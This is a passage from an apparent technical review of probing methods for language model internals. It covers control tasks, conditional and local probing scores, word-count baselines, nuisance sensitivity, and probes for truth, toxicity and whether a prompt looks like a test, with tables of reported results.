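Here c is a control function that removes the context from R. It identifies the word type from R, then looks up a fixed vector for that type. One version looks up a fastText embedding from a separate model trained on large amounts of text. Another uses a "one-hot" embedding, which starts out random and which the probe adjusts using its training labels. The one-hot version can only memorize words, while fastText also provides type-level information.

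Pimentel and colleagues applied this to the output vectors of multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 MLP probes with different settings and kept the best. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech remain in five of the languages:

| Language | No vector | One-hot | fastText | BERT | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
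| Korean | 3.04 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

BERT improved on fastText in only five of the eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on the sentence, it did so in all eleven, with gains from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 in English.

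In theory the gain cannot be negative, because c(R) is computed from R and so cannot contain information that R lacks. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to limited training data. A probe on BERT has to learn to recognize each word from its contextual vectors, whereas a probe on fastText receives the word's embedding directly. The gain also depends on the baseline. In Turkish, fastText leaves 0.65 bits less uncertainty than the one-hot embedding, so BERT has a clear gain over one-hot embeddings, which only let the probe memorize words, but none over fastText.

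The study does not report how the gain changes across layers. With the ideal probes its theory assumes, the gain would be the same at every contextual layer, because it would equal the information about the concept that the sentence adds beyond the word itself.

### Conditional probing

Pimentel and colleagues show that their gain equals a conditional mutual information, meaning the information in R about T for someone who already has c(R). In practice, as Hewitt and colleagues observe, they still train one probe on each vector and subtract, which is baselined probing. Conditional probing instead gives the baseline to both probes:

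conditional score(ℓ) = score([h(0); h(ℓ)]) − score([h(0); 0])

The square brackets mean the two vectors are placed end to end. In the second probe, zeros replace the layer ℓ vector. A linear probe on the combined vector computes W₀·h(0) + W₁·h(ℓ) + b, with separate weights for the two layers, so layer ℓ only has to supply what is missing from layer 0.

Hewitt and colleagues measure the score in bits of "usable information", the reduction in uncertainty that the best probe of a chosen type, such as a linear one, can achieve. Unlike mutual information, it can increase from layer to layer, because a layer can put information into a form that a linear probe can read.

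With ideal probes, the conditional score is never lower than the baselined one, since the combined probe can ignore layer 0. The difference between the two is

score([h(0); h(ℓ)]) − score(h(ℓ))

which is what a probe on layer ℓ would gain from having the embedding back. It measures how much of the word's own contribution has become hard to read by layer ℓ.

Hewitt and colleagues first tested the method on ELMo, using linear probes on English text. The scores are in bits:

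| Property | Baselined, lower layer | Baselined, upper layer | Conditional, lower layer | Conditional, upper layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (detailed tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

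For parts of speech, conditioning reduces the lower layer's lead from 0.04 bits to 0.02 or 0.01, so most of that lead came from easier access to the word. The lower layer still ranks first, whereas Hewitt and Liang's selectivity scores rank the upper layer first. The two studies used different text and units, but their results show that two controls for word identity can rank the same pair of layers differently. The sentiment score of 0.17 is below its baselined counterpart, probably because of estimation error.

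In RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers, the baselined curve for parts of speech declined in the later layers. The conditional curve stayed high much deeper into the network, so the decline was in information already available at layer 0. Conditioning reduced the differences between layers for grammatical relations but changed little for named entities and sentiment.

Hewitt and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a word, so their layer-0 baseline included every piece of a split word. This avoids the false gains that can come from reading only the last token.

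### An invented example with peaks at layers 2 and 7

In this invented example, a test set for part-of-speech tagging has 1,000 words, 900 with their usual tag and 100 with an unusual one. The probe at layer 0 always predicts the usual tag, so it gets 900 right. Higher layers gradually lose information about the word and gain information about the sentence. For simplicity, the combined probe gets right everything the layer 0 probe does, plus the unusual tags that the layer ℓ probe gets right.

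| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tags correct (of 900) | 900 | 895 | 890 | 880 | 870 | 860 | 850 | 840 | 825 |
| Unusual tags correct (of 100) | 0 | 40 | 55 | 62 | 68 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 76 |
| Raw accuracy (%) | 90.0 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 90.1 |
| Baselined score (points) | – | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
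| Combined accuracy (%) | 90.0 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| Conditional score (points) | – | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 7.6 |

Raw accuracy and the baselined score both peak at layer 2, while the conditional score peaks at layer 7. At layer 8, a probe gets 76 of the 100 unusual tags right but has lost nearly as many of the usual ones. These gains and losses nearly cancel in the baselined score, which therefore suggests that the network has added almost nothing to the embedding.

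Half of the 8-point gain is already present at layer 1, and layer 7 adds only 0.3 points, so the later peak does not mean that the network computes parts of speech at layer 7. If emergence were defined as a gain of at least 5 points over layer 0, the concept would emerge at layer 2.

### Where the new information arrives

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that a concept belongs where the network gains the most information about it, which need not be where a probe finds the most. They therefore replaced layer 0 with the layer just below:

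local score(ℓ) = accuracy([h(ℓ−1); h(ℓ)]) − accuracy(h(ℓ−1))

Dividing each positive local score by the sum of all positive local scores gives each layer's share of the new information.

They trained small MLP probes on 1,000 sentences in each of seven languages, using a separate 12-layer BERT model for each language. One pair of tasks was part-of-speech tagging for words with their most frequent tag and for words with any other tag. The other pair was finding a word's grammatical parent (the word it depends on) and its grandparent. The table averages the peak layers over the seven models, with the share of the first three layers in the last column:

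| Task | Raw accuracy | Conditional on layer 0 | Local score | Share of layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Other tags | 6.1 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 61% |

Conditioning on layer 0 moves the peaks for parts of speech to later layers, as Hewitt and colleagues found, but barely moves those for the two syntactic tasks. The local scores for all four tasks peak near the bottom of the network. Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the most useful features for these tasks are surprisingly shallow, since the biggest improvement comes at about the point where attention first brings in context.

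In their results, unusual tags also peaked earlier than usual ones in four of the seven models. This casts doubt on the idea that the later conditional peak comes from unusual tags that only deep layers can compute, as in the invented example, because those tags should then peak later. But the probes already do well on usual tags at layer 0, so gains at later layers are small and noise can easily move the peak for these tags, which ranged from layer 3 in the Turkish model to layer 11 in the Swedish one.

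Kunz and Kuhlmann stress that their results are not robust across models. The models differ in language, training data and other details, so the study cannot show what causes the variation.

### Cumulative scores and the order of linguistic tasks

Tenney and colleagues had used another way of keeping the embedding available. The gains behind their expected layer come from probes that read a weighted mix of layers:

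mixed vector(ℓ) = γ · Σ s(k) · h(k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, ℓ

gain(ℓ) = score(mixed vector(ℓ)) − score(mixed vector(ℓ−1))

The weights s(k) are positive and add up to 1, γ is a scaling factor, and the probe learns them all during training. The mix has only one weight per layer, so the probe has less freedom to combine the word with its context than when the two vectors are concatenated.

In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, ordering the tasks by expected layer gave the same order in which older language software handled them: parts of speech, constituents (phrases), grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. The order was similar in BERT-base. The expected layer excludes layer 0, so parts of speech do not come first simply because many tags are already correct there.

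For many tasks, however, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, whereas probes with access to the whole network put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts that work for easy examples, while difficult ones may need many more layers. As with the local scores, information about a concept starts to appear long before the layers most useful for it.

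Averaging over examples can also make one task appear to come later than another when the two differ only in their share of easy examples. Suppose that in both tasks the easy examples need one layer and the hard ones need twelve. If 80% of the examples are easy in one task and 40% in the other, the expected layers are 3.2 and 7.6.

Individual sentences did not always follow the order either. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes of BERT-base's early layers favored the label for a place for Toronto. They switched to the label for an organization, here a sports team, only after they had identified Toronto as the thing "smoked". The entity label thus changed after the semantic role had become clear, the reverse of the usual order.

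Later studies weakened the idea of a neat sequence. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) found a rough sequence for Dutch in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT. But information about parts of speech was spread over different layers, so they suggest combining layers instead of choosing the single best one. By Kunz and Kuhlmann's local scores, information about the unusual tags, which should be harder, emerged slightly earlier than information about the usual ones.

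*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), a study of analogical reasoning, cites two further challenges. Niu and colleagues (2022) showed that reported layer effects may be artefacts of position and training dynamics. He and colleagues (2024) found that grammatical features are spread throughout GPT-2 and that their distribution varies with sentence complexity. According to *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), research that assigns linguistic abilities to layers has largely fallen out of use because earlier methods could not disentangle their results.

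### Words alone, in a template and in many sentences

Instead of subtracting the embedding, one can run the word through the network without any context. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared three ways of obtaining a vector for each word at each layer:

- the word alone
- the word in the template "What is the meaning of the word …?"
- the average of the word's vectors in 50 sentences from web text

Five of their ten models are BERT-style and five are larger GPT-style ones, including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B.

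Both kinds of context improved the scores for all 58 word properties. Median selectivity rose by 0.112, and averaging over many sentences did better than using the template. Scores for isolated words peaked in later layers and varied more from layer to layer. With context, scores stayed at 80 to 90% of their peak through much of the network. A study that used only isolated words would therefore tend to place the same properties in later layers.

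Each word has a single rating, whatever sentence it appears in, so everything the probes predict is type-level. These gains are therefore not evidence of contextual information about a word's role in one sentence. The template adds the same words around every target. Averaging over 50 sentences mostly cancels what is specific to each sentence. If those parts were random and independent, the average would shrink them by a factor of √50, or about seven. This leaves a cleaner estimate of how the model represents the word in general.

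Isolated words have no surrounding context, yet the best layers for probing them were often well above the embedding layer. Later layers can therefore make type-level information easier for a linear probe to extract without adding any context. Conditional probing would count that improvement as new, because the combined probe can extract something from layer ℓ that it could not extract from layer 0, so a gain over layer 0 doesn't by itself show that a layer has added context.

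The order of the properties was more stable than their exact depth. With averaged vectors, the layers where word frequency was easiest to read came earlier than those for concreteness or pleasantness, and any two models' orderings correlated above 0.30. Tikhomirova and Wulff summarized each curve by its centre of mass after subtracting the weakest layer's score. The weakest layer may not be layer 0, so this measure can still include some of the embedding layer's share.

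### When the answer is read at another position

All of these comparisons probe the baseline and the higher layer at the same word. Many current studies instead probe the last token of a prompt, where the model is about to answer. The layer-0 vector at that token contains nothing about the word being studied, so subtracting its score removes none of that word's share.

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) solved this by taking the baseline from the word itself. They probed 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for facts about spelling. For one prompt, they used an incomplete statement about spelling, such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is', and probed its final token. For the other, they used a neutral sentence, 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.', and probed the word's own tokens. Because the models are GPT-style, the activations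 at those tokens depended only on the opening 'The word "' and the word itself.

No test word appeared in the probe's training data. Scores were measured against a floor, the best result a predictor could reach from simple facts about the word, such as its length or which letters it contains.

In the neutral sentence, the word's tokens encoded its first letter, last letter and most frequent letter above the floor in all 16 models. Without worked examples in the prompt, layer 0 accounted for 73% of the margin above the floor for the last letter and 82% for the most frequent letter. For the first letter, it accounted for only 53 to 56%. Later layers added the rest, although the words before the target word gave no clue to its spelling.

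At the end of the question, the scores had two phases. For the last letter, accuracy averaged 75% in the first quarter of the network, with a bump at about 10% of the depth that was similar in models of all sizes. Acharya and colleagues suggest that attention may carry the spelling from the neighbouring word. With a layer-0 baseline at the answer position, all of this would count as new information, though much of it may be the word's stored spelling moved to a new position.

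Scores rose again past the halfway point, much more in larger models. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the score reached 0.257 above the floor at the answer position and 0.307 at the word's own tokens. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it reached 0.434 at the answer position and 0.344 at the word's own tokens. The answer-position score minus the word-token score increased by about 0.09 for each tenfold increase in parameters.

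At least in the larger models, the late signal is more than a copy of what a linear probe can read at the word. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether it comes from computing the answer, combining the word's tokens or changing the format of existing information. They did not run a control with random labels, but they tested the probe on held-out words, so it can't be relying on a memorized list of whole words.

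### When subtraction misleads

If layer 0 is already close to the maximum score, there is little left to gain. A rise from 97% to 99% is only 2 points, but it removes two-thirds of the errors. A rise from 70% to 80% is 10 points and removes one-third. One remedy is to divide by the room that remains:

share of errors removed(ℓ) = [accuracy(ℓ) − accuracy(0)] / [1 − accuracy(0)]

This makes concepts with different starting points easier to compare, but it also magnifies noise. At 97% accuracy on 1,000 independent examples, the standard error is about 0.54 points, and dividing by 0.03 raises it to 18 points. Scores in bits help because they can improve when the probe assigns higher probabilities to the correct labels, even if accuracy stays the same. Testing only examples that layer 0 gets wrong leaves more room for improvement, but these examples are harder than ordinary text and can include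 labelling mistakes.

A weakness of conditional probing is that the combined probe reads twice as many inputs as the baseline, which roughly doubles the number of words a linear probe is guaranteed to fit. If the same words recur in training and testing, part of the gain may come from memorizing more of them. Shuffling the layer-ℓ vectors among occurrences of the same word can test this. Any gain that remains after shuffling comes from the word type, while the part that disappears depends on the particular sentence.

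If the word alone determines a concept, such as "names an animal", we should expect a gain near zero. If a probe scored 97% on held-out words at layer 0 and at every layer above, its conditional score would be close to zero throughout, because the later layers do not make the concept easier to read than it is at layer 0. A rule based on gains might wrongly classify such a concept as never emerging.

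## Do probes for truth, toxicity and other abstract concepts pass these tests?

The evidence that probes detect more than vocabulary is strongest for truth, because word counts cannot separate true statements from false ones when each name occurs equally often in both. The evidence is weaker for toxicity, emotion and ambition, which can largely be predicted from the words in a text.

Truth, toxicity and similar abstract concepts are properties of a whole sentence or text, so a control task that assigns one random label to each word type can't be applied directly. Most studies instead compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the words, or edit the words and measure how the probe's score changes.

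### Averages and last tokens

A probe for a sentence-level concept needs one vector per text. Most studies use either the average of all token vectors or the last token's vector, and information about word identity reaches the probe differently in each case.

At layer 0, the average of the token vectors is only a bag of words. The last token is often just a full stop, and its vector contains no information about the rest of the text until attention has copied some into it.

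*What are They Thinking?* compared the two in Llama-3-8B for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. A language model wrote pairs of short texts from the same sentence template, one with the concept and one without. One pair for ambition was "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". The study discarded pairs with obvious giveaways, such as words beginning with "ambit" or "aspir".

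The average at layer 0 still reached 87% for ambition, while the last token at layer 0 stayed close to 50%. Removing the name of a concept evidently leaves plenty of other clues, such as "aim" and "reach". The last-token probes improved quickly with depth, as these accuracies (%) for two of the concepts show:

| Model | Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Ambition | 81 | 91 | 92 |
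| Llama-3-8B | Investigation | 83 | 90 | 92 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ambition | 84 | 91 | 90 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Investigation | 85 | 88 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Ambition | 69 | 89 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Investigation | 74 | 89 | 90 |

A jump from 50% to 81% in one layer looks like a concept emerging, but copied words could produce it. Leaving out normalization, one attention head in the first layer adds this to the vector at the last token:

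Σ a(i) · M · e(w(i)), summed over i = 1, 2, …, T

Here a(i) is the share of attention on token i, M is a fixed matrix and e(w(i)) is the token's embedding. A linear probe with weights u gives each vocabulary item v the fixed score u·M·e(v) and sums these scores, weighted by attention. The result is a weighted bag of words, so a last-token probe at layer 1 can rely on vocabulary almost as directly as a probe on the layer 0 average.

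The layer-0 average is therefore a better baseline for a last-token probe than the last token's own embedding. For ambition in Llama-3-8B, the best last-token score in the table is 42 points above guessing but only 5 points above the layer-0 average. With about 2,400 test texts, a 5-point gap is well beyond chance variation, so the later layers contribute something. But if we said a concept emerges at the first layer where the probe reaches 80%, ambition would emerge at layer 0 for the average and layer 1 for the last token.

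The study's own controls do not rule out a probe that only adds up word scores. The study trained probes on random labels or random input tokens, and accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer. But the random labels were assigned to individual texts, not to words, and the test labels stayed real. Any probe would score about 50% under those conditions, including one that only adds up word scores.

Another control reduced the vectors to a few dimensions without using the labels. With 80 dimensions instead of 4,096, accuracy for ambition in Llama-3-8B was 82% at layer 1, 80% at layer 15 and 88% at the last layer. Layer 15 lost the 10-point lead over layer 1 that it had with the full vectors, so that lead depended on directions the compression removed. Those directions may carry the concept in a subtle form, or they may help a large probe fit more of the vocabulary. This experiment can't distinguish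 between the two explanations.

The study also applied its probes to 50 stories per concept, each with 32 sentences, only two of which expressed the concept. The score of the last-token probe at layer 13 rose above its threshold in those two sentences and fell below it afterwards. A running average over the whole story did not show this pattern, and the paper takes this as support for the view that the model does more than count words. The result rules out a count over the whole story. But if the last token attends mostly to recent words, a probe that only counted words in the current sentence would rise and fall in the same way.

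### Comparing probes with word counts

A direct way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from vocabulary is to train a classifier on the text instead of the model's activations. The classifier usually takes TF-IDF features, which measure how often each word occurs in a text and give less weight to words that occur in many texts.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compared probes with word-based baselines on a choice among ten emotions. TF-IDF reached 54.6% accuracy, a probe on the token embeddings 54.5%, and the best probe, at layer 11, 63.6%. Words alone therefore provide about five-sixths of the best probe's improvement over the 10% expected from guessing. A control with shuffled training labels scored 10.6%, close to guessing, and so did not reveal how much of the probe's accuracy could come from words alone.

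Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score available from a chosen set of simple inputs, such as the wording of a text, and the ceiling is the best score available from the full input:

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This method lets the researcher choose a baseline to fit the question, whereas conditional probing takes its baseline from the model's layer 0. Garg reanalysed four well-known claims about what language models represent: geography, the state of an Othello board, truth and the demographics of users. Some of the claims held up, but the text itself largely accounted for others.

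*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found large differences between concepts too. TF-IDF alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), because slurs and typical attack phrases identify most cases. On sentiment, TF-IDF reached 0.83, while a method based on activations reached 0.97. The paper attributes this gap to meanings that word counts miss, and gives "not bad" as an example. However, its TF-IDF features include pairs of adjacent words, so the classifier can use that phrase. Sarcasm and negation across longer distances are more likely explanations.

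If the ceiling is a perfect score, the headroom formula gives these shares for three concepts:

| Concept | Measure | Words alone | Best activation score | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten emotions | accuracy (%) | 54.6 | 63.6 | 20% |
| Ambition | accuracy (%) | 87 | 92 | 38% |
| Sentiment | AUROC | 0.83 | 0.97 | 82% |

The shares are only roughly comparable because the models, datasets and measures differ, and because the words-only figure for ambition comes from the layer-0 average. The true share for emotions is probably higher than 20%, since readers often disagree about which of ten labels fits a text, which makes a perfect score an unrealistic ceiling.

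Headroom also changes with the data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, then changed the balance of noise in the data. The probe recovered about 80% of the headroom in both cases, even though its R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, because the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The gain from conditional probing roughly halved. Comparing the datasets by R² or by this gain would have been misleading, since either drop could suggest that the representation had become worse.

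A word baseline needs as much training data as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a TF-IDF baseline for toxicity scored 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled texts but 0.836 with 500. A study that trains the baseline on few labels will therefore understate how well words alone predict the label.

Testing on a different kind of text is also useful, because the words that predict the label may change. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a TF-IDF classifier and an activation probe on synthetic conversations to recognize those with serious possible consequences. The TF-IDF classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the separate evaluation datasets, so the probe must have learned something that carries over better than word counts.

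### Toxicity in the first layer and at layer 22

Palit and colleagues traced how probe scores for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning arise inside Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They trained their probes on the last token of texts with at most 60 tokens, using 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples per concept. Their belief point, the layer with the steepest rise in the average score of positive examples, was as follows:

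| Concept | Gemma-2-2B, 26 layers | Accuracy there (%) | Llama-3.2-1B, 16 layers | Accuracy there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 | 88.2 | 1 | 55.2 |
| Reasoning | 15 | 87.6 | 9 | 76.5 |
| Sentiment | 21 | 80.1 | 15 | 63.0 |
| Toxicity | 22 | 90.0 | 14 | 90.9 |

They plot the score curves after subtracting each concept's score at layer 0. This removes any constant offset and the contribution of the last token's own embedding. It doesn't remove the contribution of words that attention copies from elsewhere in the text, so a slur in the middle of a sentence still counts in full. The subtraction also doesn't move the belief point.

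Another limit of the belief point is that it uses only positive examples, so a rise that also occurs in negative examples would still count. The rule can also select a layer where the probe barely works. For truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy at the belief point is 55.2%.

For toxicity, the belief point is late, because that is where probe accuracy rises most steeply. But a linear probe can already separate toxic from non-toxic text in the early layers of both models. Palit and colleagues looked for the cause with transcoders, which replace each MLP with many features, each active on only a few inputs. In Gemma-2-2B, two features in the first layer carried most of the signal. One responded to insults about mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs. Each was present in about half of the prompts, and the presence of either shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points.

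Palit and colleagues chose a dataset of toxic sentences paired with polite rewrites so that the probe could not use the topic as a clue. This works, but it makes the offensive words the most consistent difference between the two classes. A harder test would include polite sentences that quote a slur and hostile sentences without any offensive words.

The features' labels also need some caution. Palit and colleagues describe one feature as responding to expletives and slurs, but it was also present in 87 of 100 sentiment prompts, where they describe it as a sign of film-review style. It was almost equally active for positive and negative reviews. The presence of individual features explained little of the sentiment probe's score (R² of 0.23 at best, and 0.08 at the belief point), which is consistent with the weaker performance of word counts on sentiment.

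Their reasoning probe has a different weakness, which is that its positive and negative examples came from different collections of questions. One feature appeared in 71 of the reasoning prompts and none of the others, and it responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual". The probe may therefore be detecting the phrasing used in one collection, so its 87.6% score is weak evidence that layer 15 represents reasoning.

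### Why truth is harder to read from words

The additive rule that defeated the classifiers of Levy and colleagues also makes truth hard to read from word counts. At layer 0, the score of an averaged text is a sum of word scores, so for statements such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo",

score(Japan, Tokyo) + score(France, Paris) = score(Japan, Paris) + score(France, Tokyo)

The left side contains two true statements and the right side two false ones. If the statements have the same number of tokens, no linear probe on the average can classify all four correctly. A layer where a linear probe succeeds must therefore contain some information about how the words are combined. This protection fails if some names in the dataset occur mainly in true statements.

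Studies of recent models find the clearest signals of truth around the middle of the network or later. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) measured the ratio of the variance between true and false statements to the variance within each group, which was highest at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, counting from 0. *DePass* (2025) probed the last token in Llama and Qwen models, and accuracy improved with depth, often exceeding 90% in the middle-to-late layers.

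Truth probes on early layers can still score well without detecting truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two directions in the activations. A general direction separates true from false statements, while a polarity direction does so for affirmative statements but gives the opposite result for negated ones. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, compared with about 0.1 for the general direction. The paper concludes that early probes mostly capture polarity, a surface feature, and that the model has not yet computed truth at that depth.

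A probe that only detected the word "not" could not tell a true affirmative statement from a false one, so the polarity direction must encode more than the presence of that word. It may encode whether "Tokyo" and "Japan" belong together, regardless of negation. That would give the right answer for "Tokyo is in Japan" and the wrong one for "Tokyo is not in Japan". If so, the early layers have already combined the two names, and the negation takes effect later. Testing only on affirmative statements would then make truth appear to be represented several layers earlier than it is.

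*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions* also found that the layer at which truth becomes readable depends on whether the model can check a statement by recalling a fact or needs several steps of reasoning. A single emergence layer for "truth" is therefore an average over different kinds of statement.

Barez and colleagues' warning that a model may not use what a probe reads also applies to truth. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing features that were on both lists changed the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe used changed the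 answer on about 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%.

### When a second attribute travels with the concept

A sentence-level probe can also learn an attribute that merely accompanies the concept in its training data. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls this a nuisance and shows why accuracy cannot reveal it. Let T be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, let N be the same for the nuisance, and compare two scores:

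s₁ = T

s₂ = T + α·N, with α between 0 and 1

Under s₂, every text with the concept scores at least 1, and every text without it scores at most α. Both scores therefore have a perfect AUROC, because they rank all positives above all negatives. However, s₂ changes when only the nuisance changes.

Klein measured this by editing texts so that the nuisance changed and the concept did not:

nuisance sensitivity = average change in score after the edit / average score gap between the two classes

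A value of 0 means that the edit has no net effect, and 1 means that it moves the score as much as a change of class would. People wrote the edits for restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote those for biographies and product reviews. Two other checks by language models filtered out all but 41% of the restaurant edits and 93% of the biography edits.

The probes read the average over all tokens in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In their training data, the nuisance agreed with the concept in 90% of texts. The table gives the range of nuisance sensitivity among probes whose AUROC was within 0.01 of the best:

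| Concept | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.46–0.89 | 0.26–0.72 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.09–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person words | 0.11–0.25 | 0.05–0.31 |
| Negative product review | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.12 |

So probes with almost the same accuracy differ several-fold in how much they depend on something else. Higher accuracy did not reliably go with lower sensitivity either, and the correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the settings.

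The product reviews come closest to the word-identity problem because word lists define both nuisances, first-person words (such as "I" and "my") and negation (such as "not" and "never"). In the original reviews, first-person words are about equally common in negative and positive texts (66% and 68%), while negation is twice as common in negative ones. Yet when the training sample tied both to sentiment equally closely, the probes relied on first-person words at least as much as on negation. The shortcut therefore came from the probe's training data. A held-out word split would not help, because words like "I" and "not" are too common to keep out of the training set.

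When Klein balanced the training data so that the concept and the nuisance were unrelated, the net effect mostly disappeared. It stayed within 0.08 of zero for biographies and product reviews, but reached 0.28 for restaurants in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the nuisance direction from the vectors before training also helped. In one comparison on biographies, this lowered sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.07 and changed AUROC by about 0.001.

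Using the last token instead of the average did not solve the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the range for gender widened to 0.10–0.74, while the range for first-person words narrowed to 0.05–0.13.

Klein also trained toxicity probes on data where mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people coincided with toxicity 90% of the time. More than half the time, the most accurate probes ranked harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither group. The checks rejected most of the edits in this setting, but the ranking result doesn't depend on edits.

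The study covers seven depths per model, the shallowest about a quarter of the way up, and these ranges combine the results from all seven. It therefore does not show whether nuisance sensitivity is highest in the earliest layers, where word identity is easiest to read.

### Does the direction depend on the prompt?

For some probes, researchers write prompts with and without a concept instead of using labelled natural texts, and take the difference between the two groups' average activations as the probe's direction. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much wording matters for the concept of whether a prompt appears to be a test or ordinary use.

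Noël wrote six phrases announcing a test and six suggesting ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task texts. Directions from the same pair of phrases but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. With last-token vectors the figures were 0.98 and 0.35, so the dependence on wording does not come from averaging the added words into the vector.

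The score in these studies is the largest distance of AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the score's correlation with model size was 0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. The 36 pairs of wordings were deliberately varied, which increases the share of variance due to wording, but the range of results they produce includes the conflicting results of two published studies.

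The test set was also a problem because its positive examples were synthetic multiple-choice questions and its negative examples were real user requests, so form alone largely separates them. A direction constructed to contain no information about the concept still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. Noël estimates that adding more test items would raise the reliability coefficient for comparisons between models, where 1 is perfect, only from 0.018 to 0.021. With many more wordings, it would approach 0.54.

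## What should be concluded when the controls disagree?

Controls can disagree because they remove different sources of accuracy, so the pattern of passes and failures is a clue to which sources a probe relies on. The table shows the expected results for an early-layer probe that relies on only one source and reads the vector at the word it classifies. "Yes" means that most of the probe's score, or of its lead over the control, should remain.

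| Source | Subtracting random-label accuracy | Held-out words | Lead over an untrained network | Shuffled text | Gain over layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized word list | No: random labels are about as easy to memorize | No: the list does not cover new words | No: random vectors identify words too | Yes: the words are the same | No: layer 0 already identifies the word |
| Type-level information | Yes: random labels ignore similarities between words | Yes: new words resemble training words | Yes if the embeddings are random too, mostly no if they are trained | Yes: the words are the same | Mostly no: layer 0 already contains it |
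| Contextual information | Usually, but the margin can be small or negative | Yes, if the probe has found a general rule | Partly: random layers also mix in neighbours | No if it depends on word order, yes if it depends only on which words are present | Yes: layer 0 lacks it |

A result that comes from memorization passes only the shuffle control, while one that comes from type-level information can pass every control except the comparison with layer 0. A real probe usually mixes these sources, so its results will be less clear.

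*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) illustrates why contextual information partly survives random weights. In an untrained network, a probe separated two uses of the token "for" in program code with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.75, compared with a median of 0.999 from the first training checkpoint onward. The token is the same in both uses, so the probe's score on the untrained network must come from the surrounding code or the token's position.

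For a probe that reads another position, such as a full stop, the last column holds only if the baseline is the average of all layer-0 vectors in the text.

More data will not settle most of these conflicts, because it reduces only sampling error. *The Dead Salmons* distinguishes this error from a mismatch between what was measured and what is claimed, such as treating a probe's ability to read a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

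### Passing on held-out words and on shuffled text

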